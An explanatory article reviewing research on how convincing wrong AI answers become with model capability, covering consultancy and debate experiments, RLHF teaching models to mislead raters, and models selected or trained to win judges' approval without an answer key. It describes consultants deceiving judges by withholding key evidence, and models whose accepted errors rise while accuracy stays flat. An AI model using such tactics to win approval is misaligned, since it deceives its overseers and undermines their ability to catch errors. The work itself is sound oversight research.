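# How the persuasiveness of wrong AI rationales changes with model capability

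## What it means for wrong answers to become more convincing

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually gives reasons along with its answer. It may show the steps of a calculation, quote a passage, or explain why one option fits a question better than another. These reasons are the answer's rationale, and the person who decides whether the answer is right is its judge. Wrong answers come with rationales too, and a judge who cannot work out the answer independently has to rely on the rationale. The question is whether judges find wrong answers harder to reject when the model is larger, has had more training, or has gone through a process that favours convincing output.

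Developers train models on people's ratings, so a wrong answer that a rater accepts earns the same reward as a right one. When wrong answers become more convincing, developers also cannot tell from rising approval alone whether the answers have improved or only the rationales.

### How approval enters training

Ratings shape a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate or compare a set of outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model.

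Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities: whether an answer is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct answers, but training raises the reward model's score. If raters tend to trust confident prose, the reward model learns to score it highly, and the language model can then gain reward by writing confidently about answers that are still wrong. This can happen without any developer intending it and without any visible fault in the training procedure.

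### Consultancy and debate

To measure how easily a wrong answer convinces a judge, experimenters need questions that have known answers but that the judge cannot answer alone. Researchers have repeatedly used two protocols.

In consultancy, one expert argues to a less informed judge for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters, which the expert had read and the judge had not. The judge saw two possible answers, questioned the expert, and could rely on short verbatim quotations that the expert chose to reveal. Michael and colleagues present consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since in both a less informed person must rate a single source that may be unreliable. The likeness is loose, because a consultant assigned the wrong answer is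 instructed to mislead, whereas a model trained with RLHF is not and may well be right more than half the time.

In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers before the same kind of judge. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to train models, on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A rationale that persuades a judge on its own may fail once an opponent answers it, so comparing debate with consultancy, where one expert argues alone, can show how much a wrong answer's appeal depends on the lack of a reply. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, caution that outperforming consultancy is a low bar for debate, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

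### Acceptance rates and judge accuracy

The acceptance rate for right answers, T, is the share of a model's right answers that judges accept as right. The acceptance rate for wrong answers, F, is the share of its wrong answers that judges accept as right, also called the false positive rate. When wrong answers become more convincing, F goes up.

Many experiments report a single figure instead, judge accuracy, which is the share of all judgements that are correct. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers,

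judge accuracy = (T + 1 − F) / 2.

Consultancy meets that condition, or comes close, by design. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), for example, ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer, and averaged the results. The sessions in which Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the consultant provide a check on the formula. Judges were correct 74% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the right answer and 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. So T was 74%, F was 13%, and the formula gives 80.5%, close to the reported overall accuracy of 80%.

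Judge accuracy can stay the same even when judges accept a larger share of wrong answers. If T is 70% and F is 20%, judge accuracy is 75%. If T rises to 90% and F rises to 40%, accuracy is still 75%, but judges accept twice the share of wrong answers.

A low F also means little without T, because a judge can achieve it by rejecting almost everything. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) measures this tradeoff in training runs where a language model acting as judge (a model judge) decided which answers earned a reward. At the judges' default threshold, the trained models picked up between 7 and 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions. A much stricter threshold cut this to about one, but the trained models then withheld 20 to 44 answers they knew per 100 new questions.

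The gap between T and F has a meaning of its own. A model's truth advantage is how much more persuasive it is when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. In terms of acceptance it is T − F, and the formula above can be rewritten as

judge accuracy = 1/2 + (T − F) / 2.

If a model has no truth advantage, its judges do no better than chance, however persuasive it is. A model can also become more persuasive for right and wrong answers alike, so that T and F rise together while the truth advantage and judge accuracy stay the same. So evidence that a model has become "more persuasive" does not by itself mean that judges have become worse at telling right from wrong.

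The persuasiveness of right and wrong answers can also be compared in other units. Khan and colleagues gave each debating model two ratings on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. One rating covered the matches in which the model defended the right answer, and the other covered those in which it defended the wrong answer. They then took the difference between the two. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used the phrase "truth advantage" for a comparison of belief change. Models argued for a conspiracy theory with some participants and against one with others, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

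### Belief on a scale

Most research on persuasion by language models measures changes in people's views and doesn't ask them to accept or reject an answer. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose current version runs to October 2025, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. In a typical design, participants rate their position on a policy from 1 to 7, read a short argument, and rate their position again.

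A result on such a scale does not convert into F, for two reasons. First, policy questions seldom have an answer key. Whether a government should tax carbon is a matter of values as well as facts, so a shift towards "yes" is neither an error nor a correction. Second, even when a claim is plainly false, the average shift in belief does not show how many people changed their verdict. On a 100-point scale, a person who moves from 20 to 32 still thinks the claim unlikely, while a person who moves the same 12 points from 45 to 57 now thinks it more likely than not.

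Some studies fall in between. Costello and colleagues had an automated fact-checker rate the conspiracy theories that participants brought up. It rated 91% of them false, so the results bear on truth and falsehood, even though they yield no acceptance rate. Noels and colleagues also describe a study that comes much closer to F, in which Schoenegger and colleagues gave people a quiz with money at stake and language models steered them towards particular answers, including incorrect ones. For the remaining studies, a finding that some change to a model moves attitudes further is only a reason to suspect that the change would also raise F.

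### What "more capable" covers

The experiments also differ in what they vary when they compare a stronger model with a weaker one.

The most familiar way models differ is in size, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) and the amount of computation used in training. Larger models contain more knowledge and make fewer mistakes. Models also differ in post-training, which is all training after the initial training on text, including RLHF and training aimed at persuasion. Post-training can change a model's arguments without increasing its size or knowledge, and Noels and colleagues report that it let small models match much larger ones in some persuasion studies. A curve that relates persuasion to size can therefore miss much of what developers can change.

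In best-of-N selection, the experimenter samples N outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. Khan and colleagues sampled up to 16 arguments at a time and used GPT-4-Turbo to pick the most persuasive. Raising N is an easy but somewhat crude way to imitate what training for approval might do.

In the story experiments, the expert's advantage over the judge comes largely from having read the text. Kenton and colleagues object that the long-run gap between people and very advanced systems will probably also include reasoning, knowledge and creativity, so they added mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge sees everything the expert sees. F probably behaves differently in these tasks, because a judge who lacks only skill could in principle check every step but fails to, while a judge without the text cannot check claims about it at all.

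Michael and colleagues use skilled human debaters as stand-ins for future models. This tests the effect of skill at argument, but it cannot show whether larger models will acquire that skill.

### How F can rise while rationales stay the same

A larger model gets more questions right, which changes the set of errors the judge sees. That change alone can raise F. Best-of-N selection for an assigned answer does not have this complication.

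F can more than double without any rationale becoming more persuasive. Suppose model A makes 40 errors in 100 answers, of which 30 are obvious and 10 are subtle. Judges accept 6 of the obvious errors (20%) and 7 of the subtle ones (70%), so F is 13/40, or 32.5%. Model B is better at the task and makes only the same 10 subtle errors, with the same rationales. Judges again accept 7 of them, so F rises to 70%, even though the number of accepted errors falls from 13 to 7.

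A third model, C, makes the same 40 errors as A but defends them more skilfully, so judges accept half of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors (accepted) | Subtle errors (accepted) | Accepted errors per 100 answers | F over all errors | F on the ten questions all three get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 (6) | 10 (7) | 13 | 32.5% | 70% |
| Model B | 0 (0) | 10 (7) | 7 | 70% | 70% |
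| Model C | 30 (15) | 10 (8) | 23 | 57.5% | 80% |

Only model C's rationales have improved, and only the last column shows this. B looks the most misleading of the three when F is computed over all errors, but it lets through the fewest errors and its rationales are no better than A's. A fair comparison of persuasiveness has to use the same questions for each model, as Wen and colleagues do when they compute F only on questions that both of their models get wrong.

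F is the chance that a judge accepts a wrong answer, so it matters to anyone who relies on human review as a safeguard. The total number of accepted errors matters to people who use the answers. They may care even more about the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong, which also depends on T. If judges accept 90% of right answers, they accept 54 right and 13 wrong answers from model A, so 19% of the accepted answers are wrong. From model B they accept 81 right and 7 wrong, so the proportion is 8%. A user would prefer B, even though a reviewer would catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

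Something like the step from A to B turns up in real data, though with model judges in place of people. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check each other's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For the comparison of errors, they kept only the problems that every model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. In mathematics, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. In terms of acceptance, F went from 32% to 83%. (The figures in the names give the parameters in billions. The two solvers also come from different companies, so size is not the only thing that changed.)

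Zhou and colleagues held the problems fixed, so the rise cannot be due to easy questions dropping out of the set. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other surface mistakes, whereas a strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake to a tidy wrong answer. The comparison therefore establishes that the stronger model's wrong solutions are harder to reject. It does not establish the cause, which may be deeper mistakes as much as better-written defences.

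In the same experiments, Gemma2-27B beat the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points on a set of fairly easy mathematics problems. After GPT-4o filtered out the solutions it judged wrong, the lead shrank to 2.5 points, so filtering helped the smaller model more.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a counterpart to model C, a model trained to win the joint approval of three model judges that had no answer key. The share of its wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while its true accuracy did not change. Because accuracy stayed flat, this rise in F means that the total number of accepted errors also grew by nearly 80%. The model may not have kept failing on the same questions, but a shrinking pool of errors, the explanation that fits model B, cannot account for the rise here.

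Some experiments assign the wrong answer to the model, and others use the mistakes that models make on their own. Assigning the answers keeps the questions fixed, because every model defends the same falsehoods. But *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mostly mathematical paper on automated checks in series, argues for measuring false acceptance only on a model's own errors. A checker can be excellent at spotting random errors and still miss the particular ones that a given model tends to make.

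## Skilled humans and GPT-4 arguing for wrong answers

Michael and colleagues at New York University used skilled humans, mostly competitive student debaters, as stand-ins for future models. They also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in both debate and consultancy. If skill at argument makes wrong answers harder to reject, judges should have accepted more of them from the humans than from GPT-4.

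### A story the judge cannot read

The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Its builders tested each question on people who had 45 seconds with the text and on people who had unlimited time. Michael and colleagues kept questions that most of the timed readers got wrong and all of the untimed readers got right, and they dropped those that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. They kept only two of the four options for each question, the right answer and the wrong one that readers had most often marked as the best decoy.

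Judges never saw the story and could hardly draw on outside knowledge, because the plots are invented. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct, so nearly everything a judge believed by the end came from the experts.

In a debate, each expert could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. A lone consultant had double both limits, so the amount of text per round stayed the same. One round could reveal less than 2% of a typical story. The software highlighted the quotations, so the judge knew that they matched the story word for word, but experts could lie in everything else they wrote.

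After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop. The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Leaving aside the deduction for length, a judge who ends at 50% scores −1. A judge who ends at 90% scores −0.15 if the favoured answer is right and −3.32 if it is wrong. Under this rule judges do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. Experts scored log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their assigned answer, so a consultant with a wrong answer gained by misleading the judge. Leaderboards ranked everyone by average score, though judges' pay did not depend on it.

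The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' training in Jewish legal argument. They served as both experts and judges, and nobody judged two questions about the same story.

### Accuracy in the four conditions

| Experts | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
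| Humans | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Humans | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Replacing GPT-4 with skilled humans raised accuracy by six points in debate and lowered it by six points in consultancy, but neither change is statistically significant. Michael and colleagues read the changes as a sign that debate improves and consultancy gets worse as the experts become more skilled. The only accuracy difference they report as significant is the ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy (p = 0.04). The task was hard enough that judges in every condition except human debate averaged below −1, the score they would have got by stating 50% and leaving immediately.

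The evidence that skill has an effect is stronger when the consultancies are split by whether the consultant had the right answer. Human consultants with a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time (F), compared with 13% for GPT-4. If half of the human consultancies were honest, the accuracy formula gives a T of about 88% for human consultants.

| Consultant | T | F | Truth advantage (T − F) |
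|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled humans | about 88% | 40% | about 48 points |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 61 points |

The human consultants were more convincing than GPT-4 when defending both right and wrong answers, but their lead was about twice as large for wrong answers (27 points versus 14), which is why judge accuracy fell. Assuming consultants defended a wrong answer in half the sessions, judges accepted about 19 of 48 wrong answers from people and 5 of 38 from GPT-4. If the sessions were independent, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred, but they were only roughly independent because the same judges and stories recur.

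Even an F of 40% is below chance, because a judge who ignored the consultant and tossed a coin would accept half of the wrong answers. So the judges still got some use out of a skilled expert who was trying to mislead them.

### How GPT-4 gave itself away

GPT-4 supplied little evidence. As a consultant, it quoted an average of 169 characters of new material per round, out of an allowed 500, compared with 402 for human consultants. About a quarter of what it quoted was repetition. Judges also found ways to tell when it was arguing for the wrong answer. When they asked it about the other answer, or for a summary of the whole story, it often revealed which answer was right. Another sign was a quotation that had little to do with the argument around it.

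These habits may explain why judges, oddly, did better when GPT-4 was lying than when it was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who catch a clumsy lie know the answer is wrong, but they never fully stop suspecting an honest consultant because there is no lie to catch.

### Missing evidence

The researchers tagged each wrong judgement in the sessions with human experts with its causes, often more than one. In consultancy, 52% of the errors involved a judge who could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debate, the most common cause was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story, which happened in 46% of the errors. Each protocol had only about 25 errors, so these percentages represent roughly 13 consultancies and 11 debates.

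Persuasion by rhetoric and style accounted for 8% of the errors in each protocol. The wrong answers in this experiment succeeded mainly because the consultant left out information.

Transcripts about one story, *The Cool War*, show how this worked. Michael and colleagues hand-picked them, so they illustrate the pattern but aren't further evidence for it. In the story, a Soviet spy sells arms to two Cubans, and the question asks why. The right answer is that he wants them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. In the human debate, the honest debater quoted a line in which the spy leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge gave the right answer a 99% probability.

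In the human consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer with a real quotation from the story, in which the spy tells the Cubans that he favours disturbances close to the United States. The judge asked for the best evidence on the other side, then for the opening and ending of the story, then for the spy's own thoughts. The consultant replied willingly for eleven turns but never mentioned that the spy had planted the invoice. The judge suspected the consultant of hiding something but still assigned the wrong answer a 60% probability at the end.

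In a debate on the same question, GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer less carefully. Its own summary of the plot included the claim that the spy had left an invoice in a stolen car to implicate the Cubans.

Michael and colleagues expect errors from hidden evidence to become more common as experts improve. A consultant has no opponent to supply what it leaves out, so the judge has to guess what is missing and ask for it. A more capable expert would be better at evading these questions, and a larger body of evidence would make omissions easier to hide. They expect the honest debater's oversights to become rarer, since a better debater would find the decisive passage. But they concede that the dishonest debater would also improve, and their error analysis cannot show which side would gain more.

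The finding about hidden evidence also held when language models were the consultants. Using the same kind of reading task, Khan and colleagues found that human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Of 161 wrong judgements across both protocols, they attributed 74 to judges failing to extract key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, and only 14 to judges agreeing with such a consultant despite being offered no plausible evidence.

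### Two points do not make a trend

The claim that more skilled arguers make wrong answers more convincing is based here on comparing one group of people with one model, and the two differ in more than skill.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have been a poor liar partly because it had been trained to be helpful and honest. In that case, its low F reflects a disposition that developers gave it, and a model with the same abilities but different post-training might deceive far more often. The prompt may also have held GPT-4 back. Under its rules, GPT-4 could not concede its assigned answer, but it had to support every statement with evidence and logical reasoning, and nothing suggested that it was allowed to lie. The researchers say they may not have optimised the prompt enough to bring out what the model could do.

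The human consultants had practice, while GPT-4 had two worked examples in its prompt. The consultants met regularly to review sessions that had gone wrong and to share tactics, such as telling the judge that the text contained no evidence for the other answer, or appearing cooperative when the judge grew suspicious. They also judged sessions themselves, so they knew what judges looked for.

The data collection was also uneven. Human debates ran from February 2023, but the researchers devised consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the pool of participants changed during that time. Judges therefore had months of practice with debates before they faced a consultant, which may have exaggerated debate's advantage. After a statistical adjustment for differences between judges, the gap between human debate and human consultancy was still statistically significant, but barely (p =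 0.0487). This matters less for the comparison between human and GPT-4 consultants, since both sets of consultancies took place late in the project.

The experiment had only two kinds of expert, so it also cannot show whether F rises steadily with skill or jumps once a model stops revealing that it is arguing for a wrong answer.

### Later models

GPT-4's inability to lie well is now mostly of historical interest. A year later, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) credited Khan and colleagues with using suitable prompts to get frontier models to argue very well, both as debaters and as consultants.

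By 2025, models were more persuasive than at least some motivated people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz with money for correct answers. A persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success, argued for an assigned answer to each question. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a person did. They chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85% when a person did. As with the student debaters and GPT-4, the more persuasive side had a larger lead when arguing for wrong answers, although here the rate for right answers was already so high that it had little room to rise.

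These values of F are not directly comparable with those from the story task, because the quiz takers had knowledge of their own and people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. The human persuaders were also ordinary online participants, not trained debaters. Claude's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on. Its success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, and people who had seen through it once followed it less afterwards.

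*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), compared the same two protocols using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a change easily small enough to be due to chance. Judges became more confident after consultancy even though they did no better than random guessing. They had no verified quotations, which may partly explain why their accuracy was below the 80% that judges reached with GPT-4.

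### Consultancy as a worst case of RLHF

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy to make visible a failure that RLHF could produce unnoticed. They point to sycophancy, the tendency of models to repeat a user's views, as an early form of the problem. They expect such problems to become more frequent and harder to detect as models gain expertise and skill at argument.

Consultancy is a worst case largely because the expert argues for a wrong answer in half of the sessions. With T at 88% and F at 40%, as for the human consultants, 31% of the answers that judges accept are wrong. If the same experts argued for the right answer in 90% of sessions, and T and F stayed the same, that share would drop to about 5%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Kenton and colleagues also tried a form of consultancy without the 50/50 assignment, which brings the protocol closer to ordinary RLHF.

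T and F would probably not stay the same, however. The judges in consultancy knew that the consultant might be lying, so they cross-examined the consultant, for four rounds on average. A rater who has found a model right nine times in ten has less reason to be suspicious and usually has less time, so the rater could well approve the same wrong rationale more often than these judges did.

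## Consultants selected or trained to win approval

Khan and colleagues made the same language models more persuasive in steps to test whether F rises steadily with a consultant's skill. A model judge became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did.

### Making a model more persuasive in steps

The questions again came from QuALITY, and the judge could not read the story. The experts were five language models: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. In the main experiments, Khan and colleagues varied how much work went into each argument without changing the models.

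One method was best-of-N selection. The scorer was GPT-4-Turbo, which, like the judge, had no access to the story. A draft's score was the log probability that the scorer would choose the answer the draft defended. Persuasiveness grew with N but levelled off at about 16 drafts for GPT-4-Turbo.

The other method was critique-and-refinement. A critic that had read the story wrote up to 16 comments on a draft, a scoring model picked the most helpful comment, and the expert rewrote the argument in response. This worked better than a single unrevised draft but less well than best-of-N. Neither method uses an answer key, so both favour arguments that the scoring model rates as convincing, whether or not they are true.

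Model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so length could have distorted the results. Khan and colleagues therefore limited consultants to 300 words per argument and each of the two debaters to 150. Over three rounds, this capped the transcript at 900 words of argument in both protocols.

The models also tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer, even when the prompt told them not to. A concession gives the judge the answer, so a prompt could have appeared to improve judge accuracy just by producing more concessions. To avoid this, the researchers tuned their prompts to make the experts more persuasive. They gave the same prompt to experts with right and wrong answers and did not tell them which they had.

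For consultants, the measure of persuasiveness was the win rate, w, which is how often the judge chooses the answer that the consultant defends. Since half of the assigned answers were right,

w = (T + F) / 2.

A consultant can raise its win rate by getting more right answers accepted, more wrong answers accepted, or both.

### More agreement and less accuracy

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, consultants won more often when their arguments were selected from more drafts. Those with wrong answers gained more than those with right ones, so judge accuracy fell. The same pattern held across a larger set of consultants, some of which used critique-and-refinement.

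After three rounds with a GPT-4-Turbo consultant that had read the whole story and used best-of-16, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance. It scored 48% without a consultant and 92.5% when it could read the story itself.

An accuracy close to 50% could mean that the judge was guessing, but this judge was agreeing with almost everything. According to Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, it sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If a stands for judge accuracy, the formulas for accuracy and win rate can be solved for the two acceptance rates:

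T = w + a − 1/2 and F = w − a + 1/2.

With w at 90% and a at 54%, T is 94% and F is 86%. These are estimates, because w and a may not come from exactly the same questions, but they suggest that the judge accepted more than 80% of the wrong answers.

Khan and colleagues suggest that consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more because they had more room to improve. RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, and selection let them try deceptive approaches. In the debates, GPT-4-Turbo's scores for drafts varied more on the side with the wrong answer, which fits this explanation because there were more bad drafts to discard.

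Selection may also have exaggerated the effect, since GPT-4-Turbo both chose the drafts and judged the sessions. A consultant selected this way is tailored to one judge's weaknesses, which another judge might not share.

Replacing the judge with a more capable model barely improved accuracy in consultancy. Polling the GPT-4-Turbo judge several times and taking the majority verdict added 4 points to accuracy in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy, as one would expect if the judge keeps making the same mistake. But as the number of rounds of questioning rose towards six, consultants became less persuasive and accuracy improved. Khan and colleagues think the judge became less inclined to agree after more questions.

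### The part of the fall that is arithmetic

Some of the fall in accuracy follows from the way the experiment defines its measures. Combining the two formulas gives

a = T + 1/2 − w.

If T, the share of right answers the judge accepts, stops rising, each further percentage point of win rate lowers accuracy by one point. Because T cannot exceed 100%, accuracy is at most 150% minus the win rate. A judge can be at most 90% accurate with a consultant that wins 60% of the time, and at most 60% accurate with one that wins 90%. A perfect judge would accept every right answer and no wrong ones, so the consultant would win exactly 50% of the time.

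Khan and colleagues plotted accuracy against win rate, and when they fitted a line to the consultants, they added a point at a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. The point is correct by definition, because a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right half the time. But no consultant produced it, and it strongly affects the slope because it is at the far end of the graph. The downward trend among the consultants they tested is better evidence than the fitted line.

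The fall in accuracy is an empirical finding about these models and this judge, not a consequence of the formulas. The change in accuracy is half the difference between the change in T and the change in F, so accuracy would have risen if selection had raised the win rate mainly for right answers.

Even so, selection doesn't necessarily favour deception in particular. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, which are odds of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. If the consultant becomes more persuasive and both odds triple, the judge accepts 96% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones. The win rate rises from 75% to 89%, while accuracy falls from 65% to 57%. Although both odds grew by the same factor, acceptance of right answers rose by fewer percentage points because it was already close to 100%.

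Khan and colleagues' results could reflect a gain specifically in deceptive skill, a general gain in persuasiveness, or both. F rises in all three cases, so the cause makes little difference to someone who relies on the judge to catch errors. It matters more to a developer looking for a remedy, because training a model not to deceive would do little about a general gain in persuasiveness.

### Why debate went the other way

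For debate, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four of the models with different amounts of selection and refinement. They used the results to give each debater one Elo rating for arguing for right answers and another for wrong answers. Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger gap between the two. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were stronger, reaching 76% with best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo debaters.

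The Elo formula helps to explain why the two protocols diverge. If g is a debater's rating for right answers minus its rating for wrong ones, the predicted accuracy in a debate between two copies is

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)).

An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a gap of about 200 points. The formula uses only the gap, so predicted accuracy doesn't change if a model becomes equally more persuasive on both sides. In the consultancy example above, by contrast, an equal gain in odds lowered accuracy.

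The reason is that a judge in consultancy can accept every consultant's answer, while a judge in a debate has to reject one side's. A confident tone that is equally persuasive for true and false answers therefore raises both T and F in consultancy, but it cancels out in a debate because both sides can use it.

That explains why accuracy would hold steady in debate. For accuracy to rise, greater skill has to help the right answer more than the wrong one, and quotations probably had a lot to do with this. Stronger debaters used more and longer quotations that software could verify against the story, while weaker debaters were more likely to invent them. When the researchers removed the quotation system, judges became less accurate in both protocols. Judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. The right answer usually has more support in the story, so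 an expert who searches the text well gains more when defending that answer. Khan and colleagues expect debate to need some kind of verifiable evidence in other fields too.

The result also depends on evenly matched opponents, because an opponent protects the judge only if it can argue well enough for the right answer. In one tournament match, Claude 2.1 with critique-and-refinement faced GPT-3.5-Turbo with a single draft. The GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with Claude 86.5% of the time, averaged over Claude arguing for the right answer and for the wrong one. Even if Claude won every time it argued for the right answer, it must have won at least 73% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

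### What human judges saw

Khan and colleagues also recruited 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. They avoided selecting judges by accuracy because real overseers would not have an answer key. The judge questioned the experts directly in half of the protocols and read a finished transcript in the other half. In the finished transcripts with a consultant, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions.

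The final test had 47 questions and 953 judgements, with best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo as the expert. Judges were wrong 12% of the time in debate and 22% in consultancy. The difference was statistically significant whether or not the judges asked questions (p = 0.048 and p = 0.001). People who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of the time.

In consultancy, judges again erred mainly because they failed to get key evidence out of a consultant with the wrong answer. This contributed to 74% of the roughly 100 wrong judgements, while trusting such a consultant too much contributed to 14%. In debate, the most common cause of error was that the debater with the right answer chose quotations poorly (67%).

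The same breakdown gives an estimate of F. At least 74% of the errors in consultancy came from sessions where the consultant defended the wrong answer, and at least 13% came from sessions where the consultant defended the right answer but quoted badly. If consultants defended the wrong answer in half of the sessions, F was between 33% and 38%, and T was between 89% and 94%.

These values are close to those of Michael and colleagues' skilled human consultants and far from those of plain GPT-4, whose F was only 13%. The difference from plain GPT-4 cannot be attributed to selection alone, because the model, the prompts and the judges also changed.

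Human judges saw experts of different strengths, but these tests don't establish a trend for consultancy. In the weeks before the final test, they judged GPT-4 with no selection, then GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 and other variations. The questions changed each time, and often the prompts, word limits or scoring models did too. In debates that judges read as finished transcripts, their accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% throughout.

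Khan and colleagues ran a separate test of weaker experts, with 519 judgements on 32 new questions. The weaker experts were Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, which had an Elo rating of 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, rated −60. The main expert was rated 141, on a scale where Claude 2.1 with a single draft is zero. People were less accurate when the weaker models debated, in line with the results from model judges. Khan and colleagues infer that these models were also less persuasive as consultants, because judges' accuracy differed less between consultants arguing for the right answer and those arguing for the wrong one.

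That difference is T − (1 − F), or 2w − 1, so it is just the win rate rescaled. It shows that people agreed more often with the stronger consultant, but not how much of the extra agreement went to wrong answers or whether overall accuracy fell. The evidence that accuracy declines as consultants improve therefore comes from model judges.

The ratings are also a poor predictor of what persuades people. The two weaker models did about equally well with human judges even though their ratings were 139 points apart, a wider gap than the one between Claude 2.1 and the main expert.

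Still, the estimates above suggest that T had little room to rise if a consultant improved further, because people already accepted about nine right answers in ten. If a consultant won 80% of the time with these judges, the judges' accuracy would be at most 70%.

### Training consultants against a more sceptical judge

Arnesen and colleagues went beyond selection and trained models to persuade. They started with a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3. They first trained it to imitate transcripts from the two earlier experiments, then trained one copy for debate and another for consultancy.

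In this training the model wrote two versions of a speech for the same side, and a model judge gave its confidence in that side after each. The researchers then adjusted the model to favour the more convincing version, using a variant of a method called direct preference optimisation. If C₀ and C₁ are the judge's confidence after each version, the training target was for the model to prefer the first with probability

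σ(γC₀ − γC₁),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ sets how sharply the target responds to a difference in confidence. For consultancy γ was 10, so a speech that left the judge 10 points more confident had a target probability of 73%. As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, no answer key was involved.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human judges' decisions. They did this partly because the ordinary version sided with the consultant too often, 72% of the time even before any training for consultancy. They wanted a judge that accounted for the 50% chance that the consultant was wrong.

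Training models to debate raised judge accuracy by 4 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Training them as consultants raised their win rate from 36% to 50%, but Arnesen and colleagues found no relationship between a consultant's skill and judge accuracy.

This result is closer to the decline that Khan and colleagues found than it first appears. Average accuracy in consultancy was 68%. If it stayed at about that level while the win rate rose by 14 points, T and F must each have risen by about 14 points, which takes F from roughly 18% to 32%. Judges would then have accepted nearly twice the share of wrong answers, though they were no less accurate overall.

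The table compares these estimates with those for Khan and colleagues' consultants. The two acceptance rates in each row are calculated from the formulas or, for the human judges, from the breakdown of errors.

| Consultant | Judge | Win rate | Judge accuracy | T | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before preference training | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | 36% | about 68% | about 54% | about 18% |
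| Llama 3 after preference training | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | 50% | about 68% | about 68% | about 32% |
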